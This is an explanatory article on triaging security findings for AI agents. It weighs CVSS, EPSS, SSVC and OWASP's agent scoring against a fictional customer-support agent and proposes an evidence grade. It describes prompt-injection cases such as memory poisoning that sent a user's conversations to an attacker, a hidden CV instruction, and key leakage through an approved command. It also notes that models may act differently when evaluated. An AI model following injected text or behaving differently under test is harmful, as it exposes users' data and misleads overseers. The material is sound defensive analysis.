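# Application security review of AI agents: ranking findings by quality of evidence before exploitation is proven

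## AI agents, security reviews and why proof is often missing

An application security review examines software for weaknesses that an attacker could use. It usually produces a list of findings, each of which is a reviewer's claim that a particular weakness could let someone cause a particular harm. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as mail, databases or a command line. The list of findings for an agent tends to be long because reviewers can describe many ways it might go wrong, but they have usually demonstrated few of them. Someone still has to decide which findings to fix, test, watch or close, and in what order, which security teams call triage.

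### The parts of an agent

GovTech's *Elements of agentic systems*, a page from the Singapore government's technology agency, lists four components of a single agent: the language model, the tools, the instructions and the memory. The instructions are the standing text the operator uses to define the model's job. The memory holds text that the agent keeps from one task to the next. A security review should add credentials to this list. These are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses to log in to other systems, and they limit what it can do there.

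A customer-support agent at an invented company reads customer email, looks up orders, sends replies, keeps long-term notes and may refund up to 100 euros. When a message arrives, an ordinary program combines the operator's instructions, any relevant notes and the message itself into a single text, called the model's context. The model responds with text that may contain a request to use a tool, for instance to look up an order. The program carries out the request with the agent's database credential, adds the result to the context and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the reply has gone out. The model only writes text. Other software turns that text into a database query or a payment, so a firm check on the agent's actions can be built into that software.

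Text from strangers gets into an agent's context by many routes. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists web pages, documents, tickets and tool output, in addition to what a user types. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds tool descriptions, since a misleading one can influence which tool an agent picks. Hostile text lasts longer if an agent stores it in memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and five other organisations, describes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS that let text in a document or website plant instructions in the app's stored memories. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to a server the attacker controlled.

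### Why the model cannot fix this alone

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program passes them to the database to run. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database cannot read the user's input as part of it. David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent defence. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next one, with no separate channel for commands. His example is a job applicant who hides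 a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

Another argument depends less on how today's models work. An agent is useful because it acts on what it reads, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that whatever a model does with a text must reflect that text's influence. A customer who emails the support agent to ask for a replacement to be sent to a new address is giving a legitimate instruction, so a rule to ignore every instruction in an email would break the service. Telling legitimate requests from hostile ones requires a judgement about meaning, and if nothing outside the model constrains the agent's actions, security depends on the model getting that judgement right every time.

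Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to rank the operator's instructions above other text, marking untrusted passages as data, and filtering out passages that look like attacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews defences of this kind and finds that they partly reduce the risk but offer no general solution. The underlying studies are also hard to compare because they use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. Even a good result on a better benchmark could not show that no attack succeeds, because benchmarks consist of known attacks, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) observes.

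*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data, because they have kept getting past such defences in both image recognition and language models. David C is a little more guarded and sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate the problem. Neither claim proves that a complete fix inside the model is impossible, but a reviewer can still plan on some injected text getting through, because no one has shown a deployed model that stops all of it.

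Controls outside the model are more promising. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends labels that record where each piece of text came from, together with policy checks on every tool call. Code that refuses any refund above 100 euros will do so whatever the model has read. David C passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Some researchers want to prove that an agent is secure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* counts an agent as secure if injection lets an attacker learn only what the agent would have revealed anyway while doing its task undisturbed, and offers a way to check this mathematically for a formal model of the agent.

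According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, isolating untrusted text from the agent's core instructions works, but it adds complexity and makes it harder for the agent to combine information from several sources. A policy check enforces only the rules that someone thought to write down. Much of a security review consists of finding out which rules exist in code and which appear only in the agent's instructions.

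### What a review does and what a finding claims

Reviewers usually begin by examining the design to work out what the agent can access, who can give it text and what an attacker would want from it. This is called threat modelling. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it to anyone who plans to deploy an agent, and suggest starting with published catalogues of agent risks, including those from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation.

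Reading the code and configuration comes next, and shows what the system actually permits, including small gaps. The coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but it allowed one harmless-looking network command without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, including one in which injected text could make the agent use that command to leak secret keys. A reviewer who read the list of approved commands with that danger in mind could have found the gap without running anything.

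Testers also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions have no real effects, and try to make it misbehave. In red teaming, they act as attackers. A successful test produces a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration, made for testing and not for attack, that someone can use the weakness. Exploitation means that an attacker has actually used it.

Security review findings look alike because each takes the form "someone could do this harm by that route", but the evidence behind them varies a great deal. A permission setting can prove that a weakness exists without showing whether anyone could reach it. A design diagram can suggest a disaster without any evidence that the model would take the actions the attack requires. Confidence, which is how strongly the evidence supports a finding's claim, is therefore separate from severity, which is the harm the weakness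 would allow. A finding can be rated high in severity even if nobody has tested it.

### Six findings about one agent

The review of the fictional support agent produced six findings. One involves a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability in a particular product, and another refers to traces, the logs of what the agent read and did.

| Finding | The weakness | What the reviewers saw or tried |
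|---|---|---|
| A | The agent reads untrusted mail, sees customer records and can write to any address | Traces show mail text and customer records in the same context; nobody tried an attack |
| B | An instruction in an email can make the agent disclose another customer's order to the sender | A test email had this effect in 3 of 50 runs on a test copy |
| C | The agent's database credential allows writing, though the agent needs only reading | The credential's permissions include writing |
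| D | In a five-step story, a poisoned note spreads to the finance team's agent and causes bank transfers | Nobody tried any of the steps |
| E | A library that the agent includes has a CVE and a public exploit | The agent's code never calls the vulnerable function |
| F | The 100-euro refund limit stands only in the instructions, not in code | Two attempts to exceed the limit failed |

Finding A fits a pattern well known to security researchers, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an article on OWASP's 2026 report about agent security, also cites a Meta rule that an agent working without human approval may have at most two of these properties. The support agent has all three, which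 is a good reason to suspect the design, but nobody has observed it sending a record to an outsider. Finding B comes closest to that evidence. It shows that injected text can make this agent disclose a record, but only to the person who wrote the email, and the attack failed in 47 of 50 runs.

The permissions in finding C are confirmed, but they can cause harm only in combination with another weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put excessive privileges first among the risks of agents, because an attacker who gains control of an agent can do everything the agent is allowed to do. In finding F, only the model prevented the testers from getting a larger refund. Their two failed attempts are weak evidence that it would block others, since the same agent complied with a different instruction in finding B.

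Finding D describes by far the most serious harm on the list, but it rests on an untested scenario in which each step is conceivable. The flaw in ChatGPT's memories shows that injected text can persist in an agent's memory, though in a different product, and the agencies warn that a compromised agent can spread false information to others. For finding E, by contrast, a working exploit is publicly available, but the reviewers know of no way to reach the vulnerable function through this agent.

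### Why proof is scarce

It is fairly common for a review of this kind to produce just one successful attack on a test copy, and the reviewers' diligence is only part of the reason. Another is that identical prompts can lead an agent to take different actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that this happens because the model's output is partly random and because the context and surroundings change from run to run. If the true rate in finding B is near the 6 per cent that the testers saw, a tester who had stopped after five runs would probably have seen nothing and might have closed the finding. The agencies add that models may change their behaviour when they are under evaluation, so even a test that closely reproduces real conditions can mislead.

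The agent being tested also keeps changing. According to Help Net Security, seven of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracked shipped updates at least daily, and the fastest averaged one release every eight hours. A company's own agent may change more slowly than these public projects, but its operators can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon, and its supplier can replace the model. A proof of concept is evidence about the version the testers ran. If it fails on the next version, the weakness may be gone, or that wording of the attack may have stopped working while another would succeed.

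Building a safe copy of a system for testing takes money and time. The agencies advise organisations to test agents in a sandbox before deployment, but a useful sandbox for the support agent needs its own mailbox, an order database of invented customers and a payment service that records refunds without paying them. To test finding D end to end, the team would also need a copy of the finance team's agent and a stand-in for the bank. Every simplification makes the copy cheaper, but also makes its results weaker evidence about the real system. Testing in the live system avoids that problem but puts real customers' data and money at risk.

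Reviewers of ordinary software can rely on other people's work. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used product, the flaw gets a CVE, and others publish exploits or report attacks. This works poorly for agents. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) describes an open-source agent with more than 255 published security advisories, whose flaws came to light faster than the CVE process could assign identifiers. Most scanning and patching tools rely on those identifiers and may miss a flaw that has none. Ristig and Hill write for IBM, which sells security products, and they discuss one unusually popular agent. The problem is worse for an agent that a company has built for its own use. Outsiders cannot download and study it, so its weaknesses will rarely have a CVE or a public exploit, however serious they are. Of the six findings, only E has a CVE,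 because the library is a product that others also use.

Attacks on agents may also leave little public evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that an attacker who acts through a trusted agent leaves audit logs that look legitimate. Companies may therefore miss some attacks, and they may choose not to disclose those they notice. Few incidents have been recorded even for prompt injection, which OWASP ranked as the top risk for language-model applications in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

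However, AI tools now do part of the work of producing exploits, at least for ordinary software. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported that the company had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw that has no patch yet) that it believed was developed with AI. By November, Google's threat analysts had found a program that produces exploits without human involvement. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes how the program compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, infers the flaw from the difference, drafts an exploit and runs it. In a separate case, after two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers were disclosed, security researchers used language models to get working exploits within a day.

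These reports measure speed and contain little about price, though a program that drafts exploits unattended presumably saves skilled labour. They also cover published software with published patches. Nobody outside the company can compare two versions of the support agent, so the reports give no direct reason to expect quick exploits for findings A, D or F. They do apply to the libraries inside an agent. If a library has a known flaw, the lack of a public exploit is less reassuring than it used to be, because one may appear within a day. The exploit for finding E is already public. The agent is protected because its code never calls the vulnerable function, but a single update could introduce a call to it.

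## What severity scores measure when no exploit is known

Security teams commonly score weaknesses from 0 to 10 and start with those above a cut-off such as 7. The support agent's reviewers could sort their six findings this way, but the usual scores mostly measure how bad an attack would be and take little account of whether anyone has shown that it works.

### Severity, exploitability, exploitation and confidence

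Severity, confidence, exploitability and actual exploitation are separate matters. Exploitability is whether, and how easily, an attacker could use the weakness in this deployment. Any one of the four can be high while the other three are low.

Finding D, the five-step attack scenario that ends in bank transfers, rates high only on severity. All five steps would have to work, nobody has seen such an attack on the company, and the reviewers have not tested any of the steps. Confidence is the only high rating for Finding C, the database credential that allows writing, because an outsider cannot use it without some other weakness.

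A finding can rate high on exploitability or exploitation and low on everything else. For exploitability, suppose an anonymous tipster claims that any customer can get the support agent to recite its instructions just by asking. The attack would take no skill, but everything in the instructions is also on the company's website, the logs contain no sign that anyone has tried it, and nobody has checked whether the claim is true. For exploitation, suppose attackers across the internet are using a flaw in an image library to slow websites down. The agent's server has the library installed, but the agent never opens an image. The attacks are real, but the harm is small, nobody can reach the flaw through this agent, and there is little evidence to support a finding that they can.

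### What goes into a CVSS score

FIRST, a US non-profit for computer security incident response teams, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), builds the base score from eleven metrics. Five describe the attack: whether it can come over a network, whether the attacker must bypass built-in defences, whether it depends on particular conditions in the target, what privileges it requires, and whether another person has to take part. The other six describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in any systems beyond it. Scores are rated low (below 4.0), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) or critical (9.0 and above).

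The five attack metrics, which FIRST calls "exploitability metrics", rate how easy an attack would be if the weakness is real and within reach. The name is misleading for anyone who wants to know whether an attack would work on the system under review. Analysts must assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly and that the system is in whatever configuration the attack needs, so they score the library in finding E as if the agent called the vulnerable function. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk, and that teams should not use it alone.

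The metrics also fit language models awkwardly. The attack in finding B worked in 3 of 50 runs, but Attack Complexity, the metric for built-in defences, explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. Attack Requirements, the metric for conditions in the target, fits better. One of FIRST's examples is a race condition, where an attack succeeds only if events happen in the right order and the attacker may have to try repeatedly. An analyst could treat the model's randomness the same way and mark the requirement as present. But this metric has only two values, so an attack that works half the time can get the same mark as one that works once in two thousand attempts.

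Confidence does affect the base score at one point. FIRST tells analysts to limit the impact to "a reasonable, final outcome which they are confident an attacker is able to achieve". Nobody can be confident that finding D ends in bank transfers when all five steps are untested, so an analyst following this rule cannot score it for stolen money. Once an analyst accepts an outcome, it counts in full, and the score does not show how close the decision was.

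### Exploit maturity and what its default assumes

Exploit Maturity, the one CVSS v4.0 metric for the state of attacks, has four values, and the organisation that uses the software is supposed to choose one.

| Value | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Attacked | Someone has reported attacks, successful or not, or tools that simplify the attack exist, publicly or privately |
| Proof-of-Concept | Exploit code is public, but the analyst knows of no attacks and no public tools of that kind |
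| Unreported | The analyst knows of no public exploit code, no attacks and no public tools |
| Not Defined | The analyst has no reliable information |

Exploit maturity defaults to Not Defined, which FIRST's formula weights the same as Attacked, so information about exploits can only lower a score. This is a reasonable precaution when a company has not looked for exploits, but it means that a flaw nobody has ever used gets the same published score as it would if attackers were using it every day. Few people fill in the value. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, supplies only base scores, and *AEAS* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of public exploits, notes that published scores rarely include exploit maturity. NVD's analysts also assume the worst when a vendor announces a vulnerability but withholds the details.

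For an agent that a company built itself, it is hard to choose between Unreported and Not Defined on principle. Nobody outside the company would publish an exploit for the support agent or report an attack on it, so the lack of reports means almost nothing. Given the same facts, one analyst could reasonably choose Unreported because nothing is known, and another could choose Not Defined, at the opposite end of the scale, because nothing reliable is known.

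Exploit Maturity also ranks finding B, which has the best evidence of a working attack on the support agent, below finding E, which has no known way to be exploited there. The test email in B is a working proof of concept, but the reviewers haven't published it, so B is rated Unreported, the same as D. E is rated at least Proof-of-Concept because it has a public exploit, even though the agent never calls the vulnerable function.

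A company can correct some of this with the environmental metrics, which let it override base values for its own deployment. FIRST gives the example of a server on an isolated network, where the company can change the attack's reach from the whole internet to the local network. For finding E, the reviewers could set the impact to none while no code calls the function, and check again after every update. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding both threat and environmental information, because base scores assume the worst case and don't describe any particular system. Even with both, the score doesn't record whether a reviewer has only guessed at a weakness.

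### The confidence metric that CVSS dropped

Earlier versions did have a place for this. In CVSS v3.1, the Report Confidence metric rated how sure one could be that a vulnerability existed and that its technical details were right. It belonged to the temporal group, the forerunner of today's threat metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, an overview of the changes, lists Report Confidence among the retired metrics. According to Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a security vendor's review of the preview version, it was retired because analysts almost always gave it the same value.

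That is plausible for published vulnerabilities. A vendor or researcher has usually confirmed a flaw by the time it has a CVE and a score, so a metric for doubt would rarely vary. In an agent review, the strength of the evidence varies much more between findings. Reviewers can confirm finding C by reading a permission, and they have seen finding B happen three times, but finding D is only something they thought of. If the metric still existed, these findings would need different values, and readers would learn more from those differences than from the severity scores.

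MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, designed *CWSS v1.0* to score weaknesses that have no CVE. The system starts from a single finding, such as a warning from a source-code scanner, and rates it on a group of factors called Base Finding. MITRE considers CVSS hard to adapt to this kind of work. It also notes that scanning tools usually have their own scoring schemes, and that two tools can give the same weakness different scores. A team that invents its own 0-to-10 scale for agent findings will have the same problem comparing its results with anyone else's.

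### Lists and forecasts of exploitation

For published software, a team can look up whether attackers are using a flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities with known exploitation. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often treat this catalogue as the correct answer when they test prediction methods. An entry is strong evidence that a flaw has been exploited somewhere, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence of safety, because CISA can list a flaw only after an attack using it comes to light.

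The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published CVE within the next 30 days. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports that its statistical model draws on more than 1,000 data points, including vulnerability databases, social media activity and the development of attack tools. An EPSS score covers attacks anywhere in the world and cannot account for whether a particular company runs the software, whether an attacker could reach the flaw there or what the company would lose.

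Neither resource covers an in-house agent, because both work from CVE identifiers. The reviewers can look up the library flaw in finding E and learn whether attackers are using it elsewhere, but the other five findings have no CVE identifiers to look up.

### How well scores and public exploits predicted attacks

Conventional software provides a long record against which to check these methods. Shen and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that CVSS severity scores correlate poorly with actual exploitation. This is partly because exploitation is rare. Al Haddad and colleagues put the share of vulnerabilities that attackers ever use at 2 to 7 per cent. A score that mostly measures potential harm will therefore rank many flaws highly that attackers never exploit.

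*Introducing EPSS v4*, published in March 2025 by Empirical Security, the company that produces EPSS, compares methods by their efficiency and coverage. Efficiency is the share of a team's fixed flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that the team fixes. If a team fixes 100 flaws and attackers exploit 5 of them, its efficiency is 5 per cent. If attackers exploit 20 flaws in total, its coverage is 25 per cent.

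Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* counts more than 318,000 published vulnerabilities and reports that over half have a CVSS score of 7 or more. A team that fixed everything in that range would have to fix at least 159,000 flaws. An earlier post from the company reported evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities each month. Even if all of those scored 7 or more, at most about 8 per cent of the team's fixes would address a flaw that attackers used in a given month. This ceiling is rough because the two figures are more than a year apart, but it shows how much work a severity cut-off creates.

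A public exploit is often better evidence, but many published exploits do not work. Shen and colleagues examined more than 600 candidates for 47 vulnerabilities by hand and found that only 51.4 per cent could achieve their intended effect. The others were broken, incomplete, or only showed that the flaw existed. Suciu and colleagues had earlier tried to improve predictions by analysing proof-of-concept code. Shen and colleagues consider that work helpful for setting priorities, but say it offers no systematic way to judge whether an existing exploit is usable. The reviewers of the support agent should therefore not assume that the public exploit for finding E works until someone has run it.

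EPSS has improved considerably. Empirical Security scheduled version 5 for release on 15 June 2026 and compared it with version 4 on data from 4 May. The test measures how well a model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1.0, and a random one scores about 0.025. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 0.633. Both are far better than chance, but they still rank many exploited flaws too low or harmless ones too high. The company tested its own product, and it can count only the attacks that somebody detected.

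These results cover published software, and no comparable record exists for in-house agents, so they do not show that 2 to 7 per cent of the support agent's findings will lead to attacks. However, severity predicted the likelihood of attack poorly even when analysts had confirmed the flaws and could describe them precisely. There is no reason to expect it to do better with an agent, where some of the flaws may not exist.

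### SSVC replaces the score with a decision

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) tells an organisation how to respond to a flaw instead of giving the flaw a numeric score. CERT/CC, a vulnerability research group at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first version in 2019, a year after criticising CVSS. Al Haddad and colleagues describe the version that the university developed with CISA, in which an analyst answers four questions: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it would do, and how far it would harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. A decision tree turns the answers into one of four instructions: *Track* (watch the flaw and do nothing unless circumstances change), *Track\** (watch it more closely), *Attend* (take some action, such as adding a temporary protection), or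 *Act* (fix it immediately).

The answer to the last question depends entirely on the organisation. CISA publishes answers to the other three for tens of thousands of CVEs but leaves this one blank, so Al Haddad and colleagues invented three organisations to answer it for: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. A flaw that attackers are already using could require immediate action at the power plant and much less at the leisure centre. CVSS can express some of this difference if someone fills in its environmental metrics, but SSVC requires the analyst to consider it.

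SSVC needs no CVE because people answer its questions by hand, so it could produce a decision for all six findings about the support agent. But for a system that nobody outside the company can study, the answer to the question about exploitation will nearly always be that there are no known attacks, whether the reviewers have watched the attack succeed or only imagined it. Findings B and D would get the same answer, and the decision tree would separate them only by their consequences, which again favours D. The method is also slow because an analyst must assess each finding. Language models could do some of that work, but all four that Al Haddad and colleagues tested tended to overstate the risk, and Ullah and colleagues recommend using such systems to gather evidence, not to rank findings on their own.

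| Method | What it expresses | Use for an in-house finding without a CVE |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS v4.0 base score | Severity in the worst case | Possible if the reviewers can name an outcome they are confident of |
| CVSS v4.0 Exploit Maturity | Public exploits and known attacks | Possible, but nearly every finding gets the same value |
| CISA's catalogue | Known exploitation | None |
| EPSS | Probability of exploitation within 30 days | None |
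| SSVC | What the organisation should do | Possible, but a private test leaves the exploitation answer unchanged |

### OWASP's score for agents

Westcott (2026) writes in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* that CVE-based methods "were not built for" AI agents. Several groups have proposed alternatives, the most detailed of which is OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced version 0.8, which appears to be the latest, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Unlike EPSS, AIVSS does not require a CVE.

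OWASP starts from the idea that an agent amplifies ordinary flaws. A flaw that lets an attacker read a database does more damage in an agent that can interpret the results and email them to a competitor than in a program that prints reports. An assessor therefore begins with a CVSS v4.0 base score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do. The uplift depends on ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, contact with other agents, and the ability to modify itself.

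The support agent might get 1 each for autonomy, natural language, unpredictability and memory. It might get 0.5 each for tools, context, opacity and contact with other agents, and 0 for the other two, because it uses a fixed identity and cannot change itself. That makes a factor sum of 6.0. The rest is arithmetic:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

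OWASP calls the uplift AARS, for Agentic AI Risk Score. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if partial and 0.67 if strong. The threat multiplier is the only part of the formula that reflects evidence of an attack. It is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.

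One of OWASP's examples is a cascading failure, in which an attacker sends a crafted message through a customer-facing agent and causes errors in the agents behind it. Its CVSS score is 7.1, which leaves a gap of 2.9 to the maximum of 10, and its factor sum of 8.0 means that 80 per cent of that gap, or 2.32, counts towards the uplift. With the default multiplier, the uplift is 2.25 and the final score is 9.4, which is critical. If nobody has ever demonstrated the attack, the uplift falls to 1.16 and the score to 8.3, which is high. In another example, a disgruntled employee plants false information in the database that a public-relations agent relies on. This attack has a CVSS score of 5.8 and a factor sum of 7.5, and its final score drops from 8.9 to 7.4 if nobody has ever demonstrated it.

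OWASP uses the default multiplier in all ten of its worked examples. The last column of the table shows each score recalculated with the multiplier for a theoretical flaw.

| OWASP's example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS with the default (0.97) | AIVSS if unreported (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 critical | 9.7 critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 critical | 9.2 critical |
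| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 critical | 8.3 high |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 critical | 9.7 critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 critical | 8.4 high |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 high | 7.4 high |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 critical | 8.1 high |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 critical | 9.5 critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 high | 6.8 medium |
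| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 high | 4.7 medium |

Seven of OWASP's ten examples score critical by default, and the other three score high. With the lower multiplier, four are critical, four are high and two are medium. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks, so an ordinary review would probably produce lower scores. Still, only three of the ten were critical on CVSS alone.

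### Why evidence hardly moves a high score

The threat multiplier applies only to the uplift that AIVSS adds to the CVSS score. Going from a working exploit to none changes the result by at most 0.47 times the gap between the CVSS score and 10, which is less than 0.3 of a point for a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4. Even a multiplier of zero would leave that flaw's score at 9.4. The base score used in the formula also includes FIRST's worst-case assumption, because a flaw is scored as if it were under attack when an analyst leaves Exploit Maturity undefined. The threat multiplier does not correct for that assumption.

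Suppose the reviewers gave finding B, the disclosure of another customer's order, a CVSS score of 5.3, and that they scored finding D at 9.4 for the bank transfers, against FIRST's rule about confident outcomes. With a factor sum of 6.0 and no mitigation, B scores 8.0 with the multiplier for a working exploit, and D scores 9.6 with the multiplier for a theoretical flaw. D still ranks well above B, although the testers saw B's attack succeed and nobody has tested the bank transfers.

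If OWASP applied the multiplier to the whole score, D would fall to 4.9 and B would score 7.9. That would reverse their order, but D would then look minor even though nobody has shown that it is safe. A single score cannot show both how large the possible harm is and how weak the evidence for it is.

OWASP gives two reasons for the high default. Many attacks on agents are written in plain language, so an attacker has nothing to compile or adapt. Attackers also increasingly use AI to turn a proof of concept, or even just a description of a flaw, into a working attack. Both are good reasons to score a working exploit at 0.97, close to the 1.00 for an attack in progress. They are much weaker reasons to use 0.97 when nobody knows whether an exploit exists. Exploiting finding F required no compiling, yet both of the testers' attempts failed. The argument about AI is also weaker for an in-house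 agent, since outsiders have no description of its weaknesses to work from.

The default also makes a flaw known to be under attack indistinguishable from one nobody has checked. If a company knew that attackers were using the flaw in the cascading-failure example, the score would be 9.42, which rounds to 9.4. A company that had never checked for attacks would report the same score.

OWASP holds defences to a stricter standard than attacks. It tells assessors to assume no effective mitigation unless they can demonstrate one, and reserves the 0.67 factor for defences validated under real conditions. This factor multiplies the whole score, so a validated defence brings any finding down to 6.7 or less. Teams therefore have a good reason to test their controls, but much less reason to test whether an attack works, since that result can change a high score by only a fraction of a point. OWASP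 describes the 0.67 as provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report results.

OWASP argues that because agents behave unpredictably, assessors should think in terms of probability instead of asking only whether a flaw is exploitable. But the formula has no term for the success rate. It includes unpredictability only as one of the ten factors, where it raises the score. This is partly reasonable, because a defender cannot rely on an unpredictable agent and an attacker can try again. But finding B would get the same score whether the test email had worked in 3 runs out of 50 or in 49.

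AIVSS is more useful for showing where a risk comes from. In the goal-manipulation example, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The underlying flaw scores only 2.1, and the agent's properties add 5.0. In such cases, OWASP advises teams to limit the agent, for instance by giving it less autonomy, fewer tools or a shorter memory, because patching the original flaw would change little. The advice doesn't depend on the exact score. It holds even at the lower multiplier, where the uplift of 2.6 exceeds the base score.

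OWASP also warns against reading too much into small differences between AIVSS scores. The scores are ordinal, which means they rank findings but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. The step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Teams should therefore not average scores, and should treat two findings in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equally urgent. However, the AIVSS formula itself subtracts, multiplies and adds CVSS scores as if the distances between them did have a fixed meaning.

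Anyone who followed this advice with OWASP's ten examples would have seven critical findings and no way to decide which to fix first. The project's team is working on SSVC-style decision trees meant to turn the bands into decisions.

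## Grades of evidence for a finding

A team can keep its severity scores and give each finding a separate evidence grade from 0 to 5. The grade measures how much anyone has shown about the finding in the system under review. No standards body publishes this exact scale. It combines parts of several published schemes, none of which was made for security findings about one company's agent.

### The six grades

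The right-hand column of the table follows a single claim, that an email could make the support agent send a customer's record to an outsider.

| Grade | What someone has shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: conjecture | Nothing about this system | A reviewer thinks of the attack |
| 1: conditions confirmed | Code, configuration or permissions contain conditions that the attack needs | The agent's credential can read every customer's record |
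| 2: path traced | A route leads from text the attacker controls to the harmful action | Email text and customer records enter the same context, and the mail tool accepts any address |
| 3: step triggered | At least one step of the attack happened in a test | A test email makes the agent look up a customer it has no reason to look up |
| 4: harm shown | The whole attack worked on a test copy | The copy mails an invented customer's record to the tester |
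| 5: exploitation observed | An attacker has used the weakness in this deployment | The live agent's logs show a record going to a stranger whose email asked for it |

The grade reflects the evidence for the claimed harm, so the confirmed write permission in finding C is not enough by itself for a high grade.

In ordinary software, a carefully traced path can come close to proof, since the code usually does the same thing each time. A path through an agent includes a decision by the model, which nobody can predict by reading the code. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) proposes a framework for testing agents in which an assessment is valid only if its evidence is sufficient to establish the property in question. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, cannot establish how an agent will behave. Grade 2 therefore covers every part of the path except the model's decision to follow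 it, and reviewers have to run the agent to learn more.

Grade 4 requires a single test that covers the whole attack. If testers trigger each half in a separate test, they may miss something that prevents the two from working together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies the same rule to published research, treating a route made up of separately demonstrated steps as a scenario until one observation covers all of it.

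The boundary between grades 4 and 5 can be hard to draw. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving agents, labels research demonstrations and responsible disclosures so that readers do not mistake them for attacks. But in one research demonstration it lists, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. A company whose live system was affected like this should probably record grade 5 whatever the researcher intended, because someone used the weakness against real users without permission.

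### Published scales for attacks and safeguards

MITRE rates the evidence behind techniques in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users can now filter techniques by these levels, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents this as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats.

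MITRE's levels cover use of a technique anywhere in the world. If attackers have used a technique against another company's agent, reviewers have good reason to write a finding about their own agent, but the finding stays at grade 0 until someone examines the reviewers' agent. Matsuoka's levels also describe evidence from any system, and they distinguish between a hypothesis, a controlled experiment, an observation of an unmodified product and a confirmed incident outside the laboratory.

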